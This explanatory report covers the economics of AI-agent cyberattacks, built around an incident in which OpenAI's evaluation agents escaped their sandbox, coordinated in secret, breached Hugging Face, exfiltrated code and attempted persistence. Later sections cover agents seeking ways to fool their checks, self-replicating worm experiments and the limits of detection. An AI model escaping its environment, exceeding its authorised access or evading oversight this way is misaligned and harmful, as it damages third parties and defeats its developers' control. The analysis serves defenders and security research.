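OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the most its models could do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed six days of work at OpenAI's offices, describes tens of thousands of agents with different budgets, some large enough to last for days. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and had no plans to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

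OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without free access to the internet. The agents escaped the test environment, and about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI called accurate.

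Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and published a timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The actions ran from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Most of them failed and "went nowhere", Fortune (2026) reported, but together they opened a way in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

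| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Surveying the target |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Getting in and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching internal systems and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to hacking tests.

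A skilled human team could have found and used the same weaknesses. Hugging Face says that agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones much faster (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents moved even faster because they shared what they found. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet and posted them, so the others could use them immediately.

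Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test, so that the others could learn from the results. METR found that, for these experiments, agents recruited others that had little of their budget left. When runs cost nothing, an attacker can sacrifice them for information. A gang that pays its intruders by results would find this hard to arrange.

### What the attack cost

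OpenAI has not published how much computation the attack used, and it had METR omit some figures on the agents' budgets from METR's report. Kudelski Security noted in July that the model had used a substantial amount of computation but outsiders did not know how much. The 3 million hours of chip time reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) went into OpenAI's investigation, not the attack.

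The cost of the attackers' tokens can be estimated very roughly. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer who ran about 100 coding agents for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens, which would cost $1.3 million at public prices. On average, each agent used about 200 million tokens a day, worth about $430. If the 700 attackers used tokens at the same rate for two days each, which is a guess, they used about $600,000 worth. Counting all 1,200 agents for the full four and a half days gives $2.3 million.

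OpenAI reportedly sells computation at a 70 percent margin, according to Forlini, so the $600,000 of computation would have cost the company about $180,000.

The incident is therefore poor evidence that agents are cheaper than people. At public prices, $600,000 would pay an American penetration tester for nearly five years, or one of Google's specialists for more than a year. A small team of experts might well have broken into Hugging Face for less, but they would have been very unlikely to try hundreds of approaches over a weekend.

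SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives another reason for caution. The test ran with the safeguards off, so it measured the most the models could do. An OpenAI customer would have had more trouble getting the same behaviour, but an attacker with its own models would also switch the safeguards off.

### Who can get computation for almost nothing

An attacker has "unlimited" computation when the price of another run no longer affects whether they start it. AI developers come closest. They run their models at cost, have the newest ones months before anyone else, and can remove the safeguards. But an agent still occupies hardware that the company could use to train models or serve customers.

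A state can build its own data centres or put pressure on a domestic AI company. Cost is also less of a concern for a state, since governments are among the final buyers of brokers' most expensive exploits. But if a state's own companies lag behind, money alone may not get it the best model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says such states can use "transfer stations", services that resell access to leading American models.

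The resellers can't make a profit by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount, so many rely on stolen accounts, according to Unit 42. The owners of those accounts get the bill. Sysdig, another security company, says this trade became commercial in early 2026, when researchers documented a campaign with its own marketplace. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* adds that stolen accounts become more valuable as the price of the best models rises.

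Some thieves use the stolen access themselves, as the man in Addis Ababa seems to have done. CrowdStrike's latest threat report, which Business Standard (2026) summarises, also describes attackers who run up charges purely to hurt the victim.

But stolen tokens aren't quite free if the thief could sell them. If resold access fetches 30 percent of the list price (an invented discount), a thief who uses $168 worth of tokens, the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range, gives up about $50 in sales. Stolen accounts are also subject to the supplier's safeguards and monitoring, and they stop working when somebody notices the theft.

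Users of open-weight models avoid both of those problems, but they need hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) lists rental prices of $1 to $2 an hour for a single chip that can run a small but capable model, and $5 to $8 an hour for a pair that can run a larger one. Once someone has rented or bought the hardware, another attempt costs almost nothing while the hardware has spare capacity.

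Such models are weaker, though. In *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (2026), the programmer Shrivu Shankar describes running about 100 agents against his own online accounts for five hours, using open-weight models that no longer refused such requests. The agents got into three accounts through flaws in his old hobby projects and two through weak passwords. They found no zero-days in other companies' software and didn't get into his email, password manager or bank. Shankar had given them little more than his name, and he thinks a more determined attacker could do substantially better.

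Only an AI developer, or a state that can command one, is likely to have the best models, no safeguards and nearly free computation all at once.

With free tokens, an attacker still has other costs, such as supervision and checking. In the earlier example, these made up $525 of the agent's $725 cost per success.

### Detection puts a ceiling on retries

The retry formula implies that an attacker with free tokens could be almost certain of getting in wherever the agent had any chance at all, as long as failures had no consequences. The attacker loses that near-certainty if each failure may alert the defenders.

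Suppose an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs against one company, and that after each failure there is a chance *d* that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. The attacker succeeds on the first run with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), the run fails unnoticed and the attacker is back at the start. The total chance of success, *S*, with any number of runs is therefore

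*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*, which gives *S* = *p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*).

If *p* is 2 percent and *d* is 5 percent, *S* is 0.02/0.069, or 29 percent. The table compares this with a company that never notices anything:

| Runs the attacker can afford | Chance of success if nobody notices | Chance of success with a 5 percent risk of lock-out per failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 28% |
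| 100 | 87% | 29% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29% |

Going from 50 runs to 1,000 adds less than one percentage point to the attacker's chance of success. Most of the larger budget goes unused, because the attempt ends in success or lock-out after 14.5 runs on average. Doubling the success rate of each run to 4 percent raises the maximum chance of success to 45 percent, and so does halving the risk of lock-out. An attacker with money to spare would therefore gain more from a better model or from staying hidden than from more runs.

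The ceiling matters less to an attacker who will take any victim. Against 1,000 companies with these odds, the same agent would get into about 290, and the attacker would lose little by failing at the other 710. An attacker who needs one particular company may decide that a 29 percent chance isn't worth the effort.

The formula also assumes that lock-outs last, and OpenAI's experience suggests that they often don't. Its agents took control of an internal service in late June, and their traffic crashed it on 4 July. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again by another route. On 19 July, agents in a separate test regained administrator access to the internal service with material that earlier agents had left there. If only half the lock-outs hold, the effective value of *d* in the example is 2.5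 percent and the ceiling rises to 45 percent.

A lot of computation helps an attacker most by allowing many attempts before defenders can react. If the company in the example takes a day to respond, and the attacker can finish 100 runs in that time, the chance of success is close to the 87 percent in the middle column. A hundred simultaneous attempts are easier to notice than one, so the real figure would probably be lower.

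The agents moved faster than Hugging Face responded. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI-based monitoring first flagged the intrusion, which took place over a weekend. The agents got administrative access less than 13 hours after they first ran code on the company's machines, and their last recovered action came at about 46 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

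### Other limits that free tokens don't remove

Some steps have to wait for others. METR's timeline shows that an agent got Hugging Face's systems to reveal internal files at about 04:40 on 11 July. Hundreds of agents soon joined the effort to get further, but none ran code there until about 16:00. Extra agents can try more ideas at once, but if ten hours of a 100-hour job have to happen in sequence, even a million agents need at least ten hours. During that time, the target may change its passwords or fix the flaw.

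Time also limits how far an attacker can push a single run, because each further step takes more tokens than the last. Claude Opus 4.6 might have needed 38 billion tokens to finish AISI's first corporate range. At 200 million tokens a day, the rate of the programmer's coding agents, that would take more than six months, which would be impractical even if the tokens were free.

Some tasks can't be done no matter how much an attacker spends. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any of its models across many attempts. METR cites an estimate by the test's makers that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, because the flaw doesn't allow a working exploit. Either that estimate is too high or models have found other ways to solve some of those tasks.

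The agents didn't give up on the impossible tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in. The extra computation produced an attack on another company, which OpenAI hadn't asked for. If a criminal leaves agents running on a target they can't breach, the agents could likewise move into other systems and attract attention there.

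An attacker also has to recognise when it has succeeded. Within hours of making contact, the ExploitGym agents had worked out how to calculate the answers to their tasks, and METR believes they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the paper about the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would check how they had obtained each answer. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for a way to fool a check that didn't exist, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

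The opposite mistake, a false report, is more common and becomes a bigger problem as runs get cheaper. Shankar's agents claimed six software vulnerabilities, but only three were useful. If 1,000 free runs each produce two false reports, and checking a report costs $15, the attacker must spend $30,000 checking them. A computer can do most of the checking for exploits, but checking is much harder when someone has to judge whether a stolen file is valuable or a company is worth extorting.

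Finally, the amount of hardware available limits an attacker. Even METR, which worked at OpenAI's invitation and with free credits, started with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, which OpenAI later raised tenfold. The initial limit was enough for about 290 agents at the programmer's rate, fewer than half the number that attacked Hugging Face. Someone using a stolen account would presumably have a much lower limit, and using all of it would make the theft obvious. Renting one chip for each of 700 agents would cost $17,000 to $34,000 a day. A state could easily afford that, and so could a successful ransomware gang for a short time, but most beginners couldn't. They could save money by having several agents share a chip, but the agents would run more slowly.

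### When an attack pays for itself

An attacker who starts with little computation could in principle steal more along the way. The attack pays for itself only if a breach yields more money or computation, on average, than the expected cost per success. Criminals were profiting from breaches long before AI agents existed. Black Basta, for example, reportedly took in $100 million.

Computation is easiest to count in machine-hours. If a stolen machine stays usable for *L* hours, and capturing another takes *H* machine-hours, including failed attempts and the search for targets, each captured machine can do enough work to capture *L*/*H* more. The attacker's stock of machines grows if this ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, just as an epidemic shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

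Air and colleagues tested whether an agent can break into a server, install a copy of an open-weight model there and get the copy running. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, though it installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself because it has no access to its own files. In one demonstration, the small model copied itself through three servers in a row in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

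Those figures suggest a very high ratio, but the researchers had told the agent where to find each server, and every server had a suitable chip, an easy flaw and no defences. If an attempt takes an hour, at the upper end of the researchers' range, a success takes about three machine-hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days, or 240 hours, for a company to detect an intrusion, so each captured machine could run long enough to capture about 80 more.

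In the real world, the search for targets could easily reverse the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that one reachable server in 1,000 has both a suitable chip and a flaw the agent can use, and that checking a server takes half an hour of machine time. Finding each suitable server then adds 500 machine-hours, and each captured machine supplies enough compute to capture only 0.48 more. The owner of an expensive chip might also notice within hours that somebody else was using it. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle.

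In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a worm, a self-copying agent that used an open-weight model, on a larger network of 33 simulated machines. Five of these represented machines with suitable chips. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, and the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. Across all runs, 306 of its 954 attempts produced a new copy, or about one in three.

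Guan and colleagues write that the worm runs on stolen computation and that "the attacker’s marginal cost per new infection is zero", which goes a little beyond what they tested. In the main experiment, all copies of the worm used the researchers' own shared pool of chips. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts to set up its model on a captured machine that had its own chip. The two results make a self-supporting worm plausible, but the researchers didn't run one across the whole network.

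The number of infected machines also grew at a steady rate at first and then slowed. If computing power had been the only limit, growth should have sped up as the worm captured more machines. The worm probably ran short of easy targets, even though the researchers had planted at least one flaw on every machine. The network had no antivirus software and nobody defending it. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes outside experts on the Palisade experiment who worry more about criminals using agents than about agents spreading on their own.

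The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't meet the condition either. They had captured machines at Hugging Face and elsewhere, but their models kept running on OpenAI's hardware. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones that had been coordinating the attack. METR thinks something outside the agents ended the runs but doesn't know what. Activity fell sharply and never recovered. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents more than a day later.

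People who use agents to steal AI accounts are probably closest to meeting this condition. Suppose a break-in costs $50, as in the campaign against online shops, and one in 20 exposes a usable AI account (an invented rate). Finding each account then costs $1,000, so it has to provide more than that in tokens. The programmer's 100 agents used $1,000 worth in about half an hour, so an account without a spending limit could repay the attacker before its owner noticed. With a limit of $200, the attacker would lose $800 on each account.

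The trade that Sysdig and Unit 42 describe suggests that some thieves profit from stolen access. But people run these businesses, and no published case shows agents' break-ins covering their own costs over any length of time.

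## What defenders can buy with the same money

An attack can cost less with agents than with people and still lose money if defenders use agents too. The hacker who attacked 1,200 online shops spent about $4.17 on each, or $50 per breach. If the shops had fixed enough weaknesses that the agents got into only one in 100, each breach would have cost $417. But defence costs money as well. In a similar campaign, one scan of a shop for weaknesses cost about $25. If all 1,200 shops had bought a scan like that for themselves, they would have spent $30,000 to protect themselves from a $5,000 campaign, before paying anyone to fix what the scans found. (The fixes would also have kept out other attackers, so the comparison is a little unfair to the defenders.)

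### Attacks and investigations on the same budget

In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues compared the cost of attack and defense by giving the same models a test of each. The attack test, Cybench, had 39 capture-the-flag challenges. Models got three attempts at each challenge, and most were limited to $2.10 per attempt.

The defensive test was Boss of the SOC, a public contest from Splunk, which sells software for searching computer logs. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for intruders.) Agents searched a fictional company's records to work out how someone had defaced its website and how ransomware had infected its machines. They answered 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total, and lost points for each hint they received after a wrong answer.

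| Model | Attack challenges solved | Published cost per solved challenge | Investigation score | Published cost per 1,000 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | $1.43 | 92.1% | $3.55 |

The models rank in almost the opposite order on the two tests. A company that chose GPT-5.5 to investigate incidents because of its hacking score would pay more than twice as much per point as it would with Opus 4.8, and get a worse result.

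The published costs are almost certainly three times too high for a single attempt. Opus 4.8's bill for Cybench was $94.58, or $2.43 for each of the 39 challenges. That is above the limit of $2.10 per attempt, so the bill makes sense only if it covers all three attempts at each challenge. Kassianik and colleagues instead divided it by the average number solved in one round. Dividing each model's bill by all its successful attempts gives an expected cost per success of about $1.06 for Opus 4.8 and 39 cents for GPT-5.5. With the same correction, Opus 4.8's investigation of both incidents cost less than $10. Someone paid $60 an hour would have to finish in ten minutes to match that, though the $10 excludes the log software and an analyst's time to review the answers.

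Kassianik and colleagues also conclude that extra spending helped attack more than investigation. They replayed each run and counted it as a failure if it had cost more than 80 cents, then compared the result with the full score:

| Model | Gain from spending over 80 cents: attack | Gain from spending over 80 cents: investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 percentage points | 2.6 |
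| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Two of the four models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on the attack test because it had already solved over 91 percent of the challenges for less than 80 cents each, and Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on the investigation. DeepSeek v4 Pro's spending limit on the attack test was only 75 cents. DeepSeek v4 Flash is therefore the best evidence, because it had room to improve on both tests and did so only on attack. Doubling its limit on the investigation to $4.20 raised its score by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error.

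The proposed explanation is still plausible. On an attack challenge, more money lets the agent explore for longer and recover from false starts. In an investigation, an agent that has missed the crucial record often spends the extra money searching in the wrong place. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 tool calls on the investigation, and Opus 4.8 easily beat it with 603. A real investigation is harder still, because nobody marks wrong answers and offers hints.

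These results are a good reason not to predict a model's defensive value from its hacking score. They can't show that attacking is cheaper than defending, because the two tests use different systems and explaining an old incident is only a small part of defence.

Some models may also have memorized the answers in training, since the contest dates from 2017. Without tools or logs, Opus 4.8 scored 50 percent from the questions alone and 75 percent when it also saw the official answers to earlier questions. Claude Fable 5 is better evidence that a model can investigate cheaply, because it scored only 15 and 20 percent on the same two tests but 88 percent with tools, at a published cost of $3.52 per 1,000 points.

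### Security as proof of work

The day after AISI published its first results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Breunig (2026) argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that security had become a spending contest. Since the best models kept making progress with larger token budgets, he concluded that a system is secure only if its defenders spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers do. He compared this to proof of work in cryptocurrencies, where computers compete by doing huge amounts of calculation and cleverness gives no advantage.

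He thinks the contest between attackers and defenders continues when tokens get cheaper, because both sides can then search more. The market value of an exploit limits what an attacker will spend to find it. If an exploit would sell for $250,000, the defender has to plan for a search costing up to that much, whatever the price of a token.

Breunig put the cost of one Mythos Preview attempt on AISI's corporate range at $12,500. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this figure prices all 100 million tokens as output, although most are input, and estimates the cost at a few hundred dollars. The mistake does little to weaken the argument, since a lower price helps both attackers and defenders. But a lower price also means many more people can afford to attack.

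The programmer antirez objects to the analogy with proof of work. He argues that enough computation will eventually solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but a model that reads the same code repeatedly stops finding anything new, and only a better model will find more. His example is the old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, which depends on a combination of several small errors. The weaker models he tried sometimes flagged one of the errors but never identified how they combined. He expects those with better models and earlier access to them to win.

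Breunig and antirez may be right about different flaws. Suppose a defender searches first, with 300 runs, and fixes everything it finds. An attacker then searches the same code with *m* runs. If each of the defender's runs finds a particular flaw with probability *p*, and each of the attacker's with probability *r*, the attacker ends up with a usable flaw with probability

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ × (1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ).

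| How often a run finds the flaw | Attacker does 300 runs | Attacker does 3,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 for both sides | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 for both sides | 2.9% | 25% |
| Never for the defender, 1 in 100 for the attacker | 95% | Almost 100% |

At $20 a run, roughly what Anthropic paid in its OpenBSD search, the defender spends $6,000 and the more persistent attacker $60,000. With a flaw that is fairly easy to find, the attacker gains almost nothing by spending ten times as much, because the defender has probably fixed it already. Outspending the defender works with flaws that both sides rarely find, and a program may contain many of those. In the last row the defender's budget makes no difference at all, which is antirez's point. (The formula treats runs as independent. If models do run out of ideas, the 25 percent is too high.)

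Searching for vulnerabilities first is therefore a big advantage, and software makers usually can, because they have the source code, which an attacker often lacks, and can search it before release. Breunig suggests a hardening phase after development and review, in which agents look for exploits until the budget runs out. Crosley reports that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview let approved defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became public.

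*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should build their own attacking agents, because tools that only detect flaws are poor at predicting which flaws an attacker would use and how.

Defenders can also share the cost. Crosley quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who noted that money spent on securing an open-source library benefits everyone who uses it. If 10,000 companies depend on a library, a $20,000 search for flaws costs them $2 each. But an attacker who finds a flaw the search missed can use it against all 10,000. Breunig accepts that attackers will also spend more on popular libraries.

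In a commentary, the British defence think tank RUSI compares worries about AI-driven hacking to those of the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools became widely available. Both attackers and serious defenders used those tools, and skill still mattered. RUSI expects much the same from AI, after a period in which some organisations are exposed before they can respond.

### Finding a flaw doesn't fix it

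Many companies could stop most current attacks without searching for unknown flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November, but said that the attacks used no new weaknesses and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

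Vauda lists the repairs Hugging Face made after the July intrusion and calls them all boring and cheap. They included replacing passwords and keys, limiting what each account can reach and blocking one route to machine credentials. One important step in the attack required two configuration mistakes at once, so correcting either would have blocked that step. A cheap fix like that can be worth more than a long search for flaws, because the attacker has to get through every stage.

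The NCSC warns that finding flaws may make an organisation less secure if nobody has a process for ranking and fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The NCSC considers fixing known flaws and controlling access more important than zero-days for most organisations.

But fixing vulnerabilities is slow, and the number to fix is growing fast. In a speech covered in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive said that by November big software suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 in a month. Every customer then has to install those updates.

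Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he explains this with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that "All offensive problems are technical problems" while all defensive ones are political. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) gives the NCSC's examples of these political problems: somebody has to approve the budget for replacing an old server, agree a time when systems can go offline for patching, and sign off a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break.

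In a hypothetical company with 50 important applications, if staff need two hours to test an update on each, one round of updates takes 100 hours, or $6,000 at $60 an hour. Crosley describes a researcher who had an open-weight model turn the public details of a Chrome fix into a working exploit chain. The researcher spent 20 minutes on it, and the model worked for eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 in tokens. That figure comes from a single session, so it is not an expected cost per success. Cheaper tokens would reduce the company's $6,000 only if agents also did the testing.

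Delay in patching matters more than the difference in price. An attacker with the Chrome exploit has more than 29 days to use it against a company that installs the fix after 30 days, but only about 16 hours against one that installs it within a day. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December, after AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Taking an old server off the internet also means that nobody has to patch it in a hurry.

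### AISI searches its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives an unusually complete account of what a defender's search involves. Over two weeks, AISI's staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own research platform, a separate version with no real data. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and tried three methods:

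- A coding agent reviewed the source code.
- An autonomous agent tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.
- A security researcher directed an agent, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand.

The second and third methods found a serious flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole chain for under £150 in tokens.

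The £150 figure covers only a success picked out in hindsight, so the whole project's cost, under £1,000, is a better guide to what such a search costs. That total is still less than a British security firm charges for one day of one tester's time.

The human work almost certainly cost much more than the tokens. The code review was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of them were exaggerated or described choices AISI had made on purpose. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, so this method took the most staff time. AISI hasn't published the hours. If three people worked full-time for the two weeks at the British freelance rate of about £550 a day, their labour would have cost £16,500, and tokens would have made up about 6 percent of the total.

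An attacker with the same starting access could have skipped most of that work but would have had to avoid detection. AISI used the same monitoring as on its live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud and ran a small sensor on each machine, detected repeated attempts to take on other identities and some unexpected traffic. At a company with only the basic system, this agent could therefore have kept retrying almost without limit. The advanced system could have limited the retries if someone had acted on its warnings in time.

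### The bill after a break-in

The best-documented cost of an investigation is OpenAI's, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of chip time and examined more than 7 billion log entries to find out what the agents had done. Experts told Forlini that this computing time was worth $4 million to $15 million, probably about $7 million. OpenAI may have diverted it from research instead of buying more, but that would have left less for research.

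If the attack's computation cost OpenAI about $180,000, the $7 million investigation cost roughly 40 times as much. Both estimates are very uncertain, so the ratio could be anywhere from six to 80. Vauda gets 350 by dividing the $7 million by the $20,000 that Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD, but those two amounts are unrelated.

OpenAI's bill is also a poor estimate of what a victim pays. OpenAI had to search its own records for anything its agents might have done anywhere, and it found four other services they had broken into. Hugging Face could start from a log of about 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face, AI agents analysed that log in hours rather than the usual days. If we guess that they read 10,000 tokens per action, the analysis used 170 million tokens and cost about $80 at the price AISI gives for the model, GLM-5.2. Two analysts working for three days at $60 an hour would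 have cost $2,880.

Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and now advises other defenders to have a self-hosted model ready before they need it. Kassianik and colleagues saw fewer refusals of defensive work. Fable 5 refused every attack challenge, but only five of its 93 attempts at investigation questions involved a refusal. The contest questions may have looked less like an attack than Hugging Face's raw logs did.

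Repairs take longer and are harder to price. Hugging Face closed the original way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced many more passwords and keys than the agents had touched, and hired outside specialists, but it hasn't published the cost. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added new controls, including more use of AI models to monitor other models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that these controls add an average of 20 percent to the computation for some parts of training. At that rate, every $35 million of affected training costs OpenAI another $7 million, which is probably as much as the investigation cost.

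## Which attackers gain and which victims become worth attacking

Many poorly defended companies have been safe only because no competent attacker had time for them. AI agents make attackers' labor much cheaper. Whether these companies now become targets depends on how much a victim is worth to an attacker, how much it costs to break in, and how hard it is to make money from the break-in.

### Attacks on everyone and attacks on someone

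*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. If *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people, a scalable attack such as spam has *C*(2*N*) < 2*C*(*N*). The second million emails often cost almost nothing. A targeted attack takes labour for each person attacked, so *C*(2*N*) = 2*C*(*N*). In both cases the attacker earns *N* × *Y* × *V*, where *Y* is the share of people who fall for the attack and *V* is the average amount each of them yields.

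One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it only broke even, the same money would have paid someone on the American minimum wage to spend an hour on each of 386 people. The targeted attacker reaches about 900,000 times fewer people, and a higher success rate won't make up the difference. In a study that Herley cites, personalised phishing emails fooled 72 percent of recipients and generic ones 16 percent, which is only 4.5 times better. The targeted attacker therefore has to find people who are much richer than average, so most people are never targeted individually.

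Agents don't fit neatly into either category. By Herley's definition, the $50-a-breach campaign against online shops was a targeted attack, because attacking twice as many shops would have used roughly twice as many tokens. But each shop cost only $4.17 to attack. The agents tried 1,200 shops for $5,000, while an American penetration tester who gave each shop an hour would have got through 83 for the same money. The agents therefore reached about 14 times as many shops, though this is still far below the reach of spam.

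Even an agent is too expensive for attacks that earn almost nothing per person. Each email in that spam campaign earned 0.0008 cents, so making it 4.5 times as effective would add less than 0.003 cents. A model that reads 1,000 tokens about the recipient and writes 200 costs 0.6 cents at the illustrative prices used earlier ($3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written), which is more than 200 times the added earnings. A model at a fiftieth of the price would still lose money.

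### How small firms become worth attacking

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a criminal's profit:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

The model explains why criminals have concentrated on popular software. A program with 10 million users offers a thousand times as many victims as one with 10,000, but an exploit for it doesn't cost a thousand times as much.

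Suppose 500 small firms use the same booking program, and an attacker can reach 50 of them and clear $100 from each, or $5,000 in total (the numbers in this example are invented). If a researcher needs three weeks at $60 an hour to find a flaw and build the exploit, that work costs $7,200 and the attacker loses $2,200. If AI agents can do it for $500, the attacker makes $4,500. A cost of $500 is plausible for badly written software, since one AI system already finds unknown flaws in WordPress add-ons for about $20 each.

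The model treats each extra victim as free, which is roughly true when one exploit works on all of them. When agents attack firms one at a time, each attempt has its own cost *c* and success rate *p*, and the profit from *N* firms becomes

*N* × (*pV* − *c*) − *F*,

where *V* is the profit from a breach before the cost of getting in, and *F* is the fixed cost of tools and preparation. Once the attacker has paid *F*, another firm is worth attacking if *V* is greater than *c*/*p*, the expected cost per success.

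The table applies this to an imaginary economy. A human intruder spends 20 hours on each firm at $23 an hour and gets into a quarter of them, so each success costs $1,840. An agent costs $10 per firm and gets into 5 percent of them, so each success costs $200. The last column uses the $50 estimated for the campaign against online shops.

| Profit from a breach | Number of firms | Worth it at $1,840 per success? | At $200? | At $50? |
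| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $5,000 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1,000 | 100,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $100 | 1,000,000 | No | No | Yes |
| **Firms worth attacking** | | **11,000** | **111,000** | **1,111,000** |

Cutting the cost per success by a factor of nine makes ten times as many firms worth attacking, and cutting it by another factor of four multiplies the number by ten again. Small firms far outnumber large ones, so each fall in cost adds more potential victims than the last. An attacker who can handle only a few victims will still start with the firms at the top of the table. Those at the bottom are in danger only if attackers have spare capacity, which AI agents also provide.

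Most private individuals are probably still not worth attacking with an AI agent. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) describes a market where infected computers in rich countries sold for $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, an attacker who spent $4 on an agent to infect one computer would lose money.

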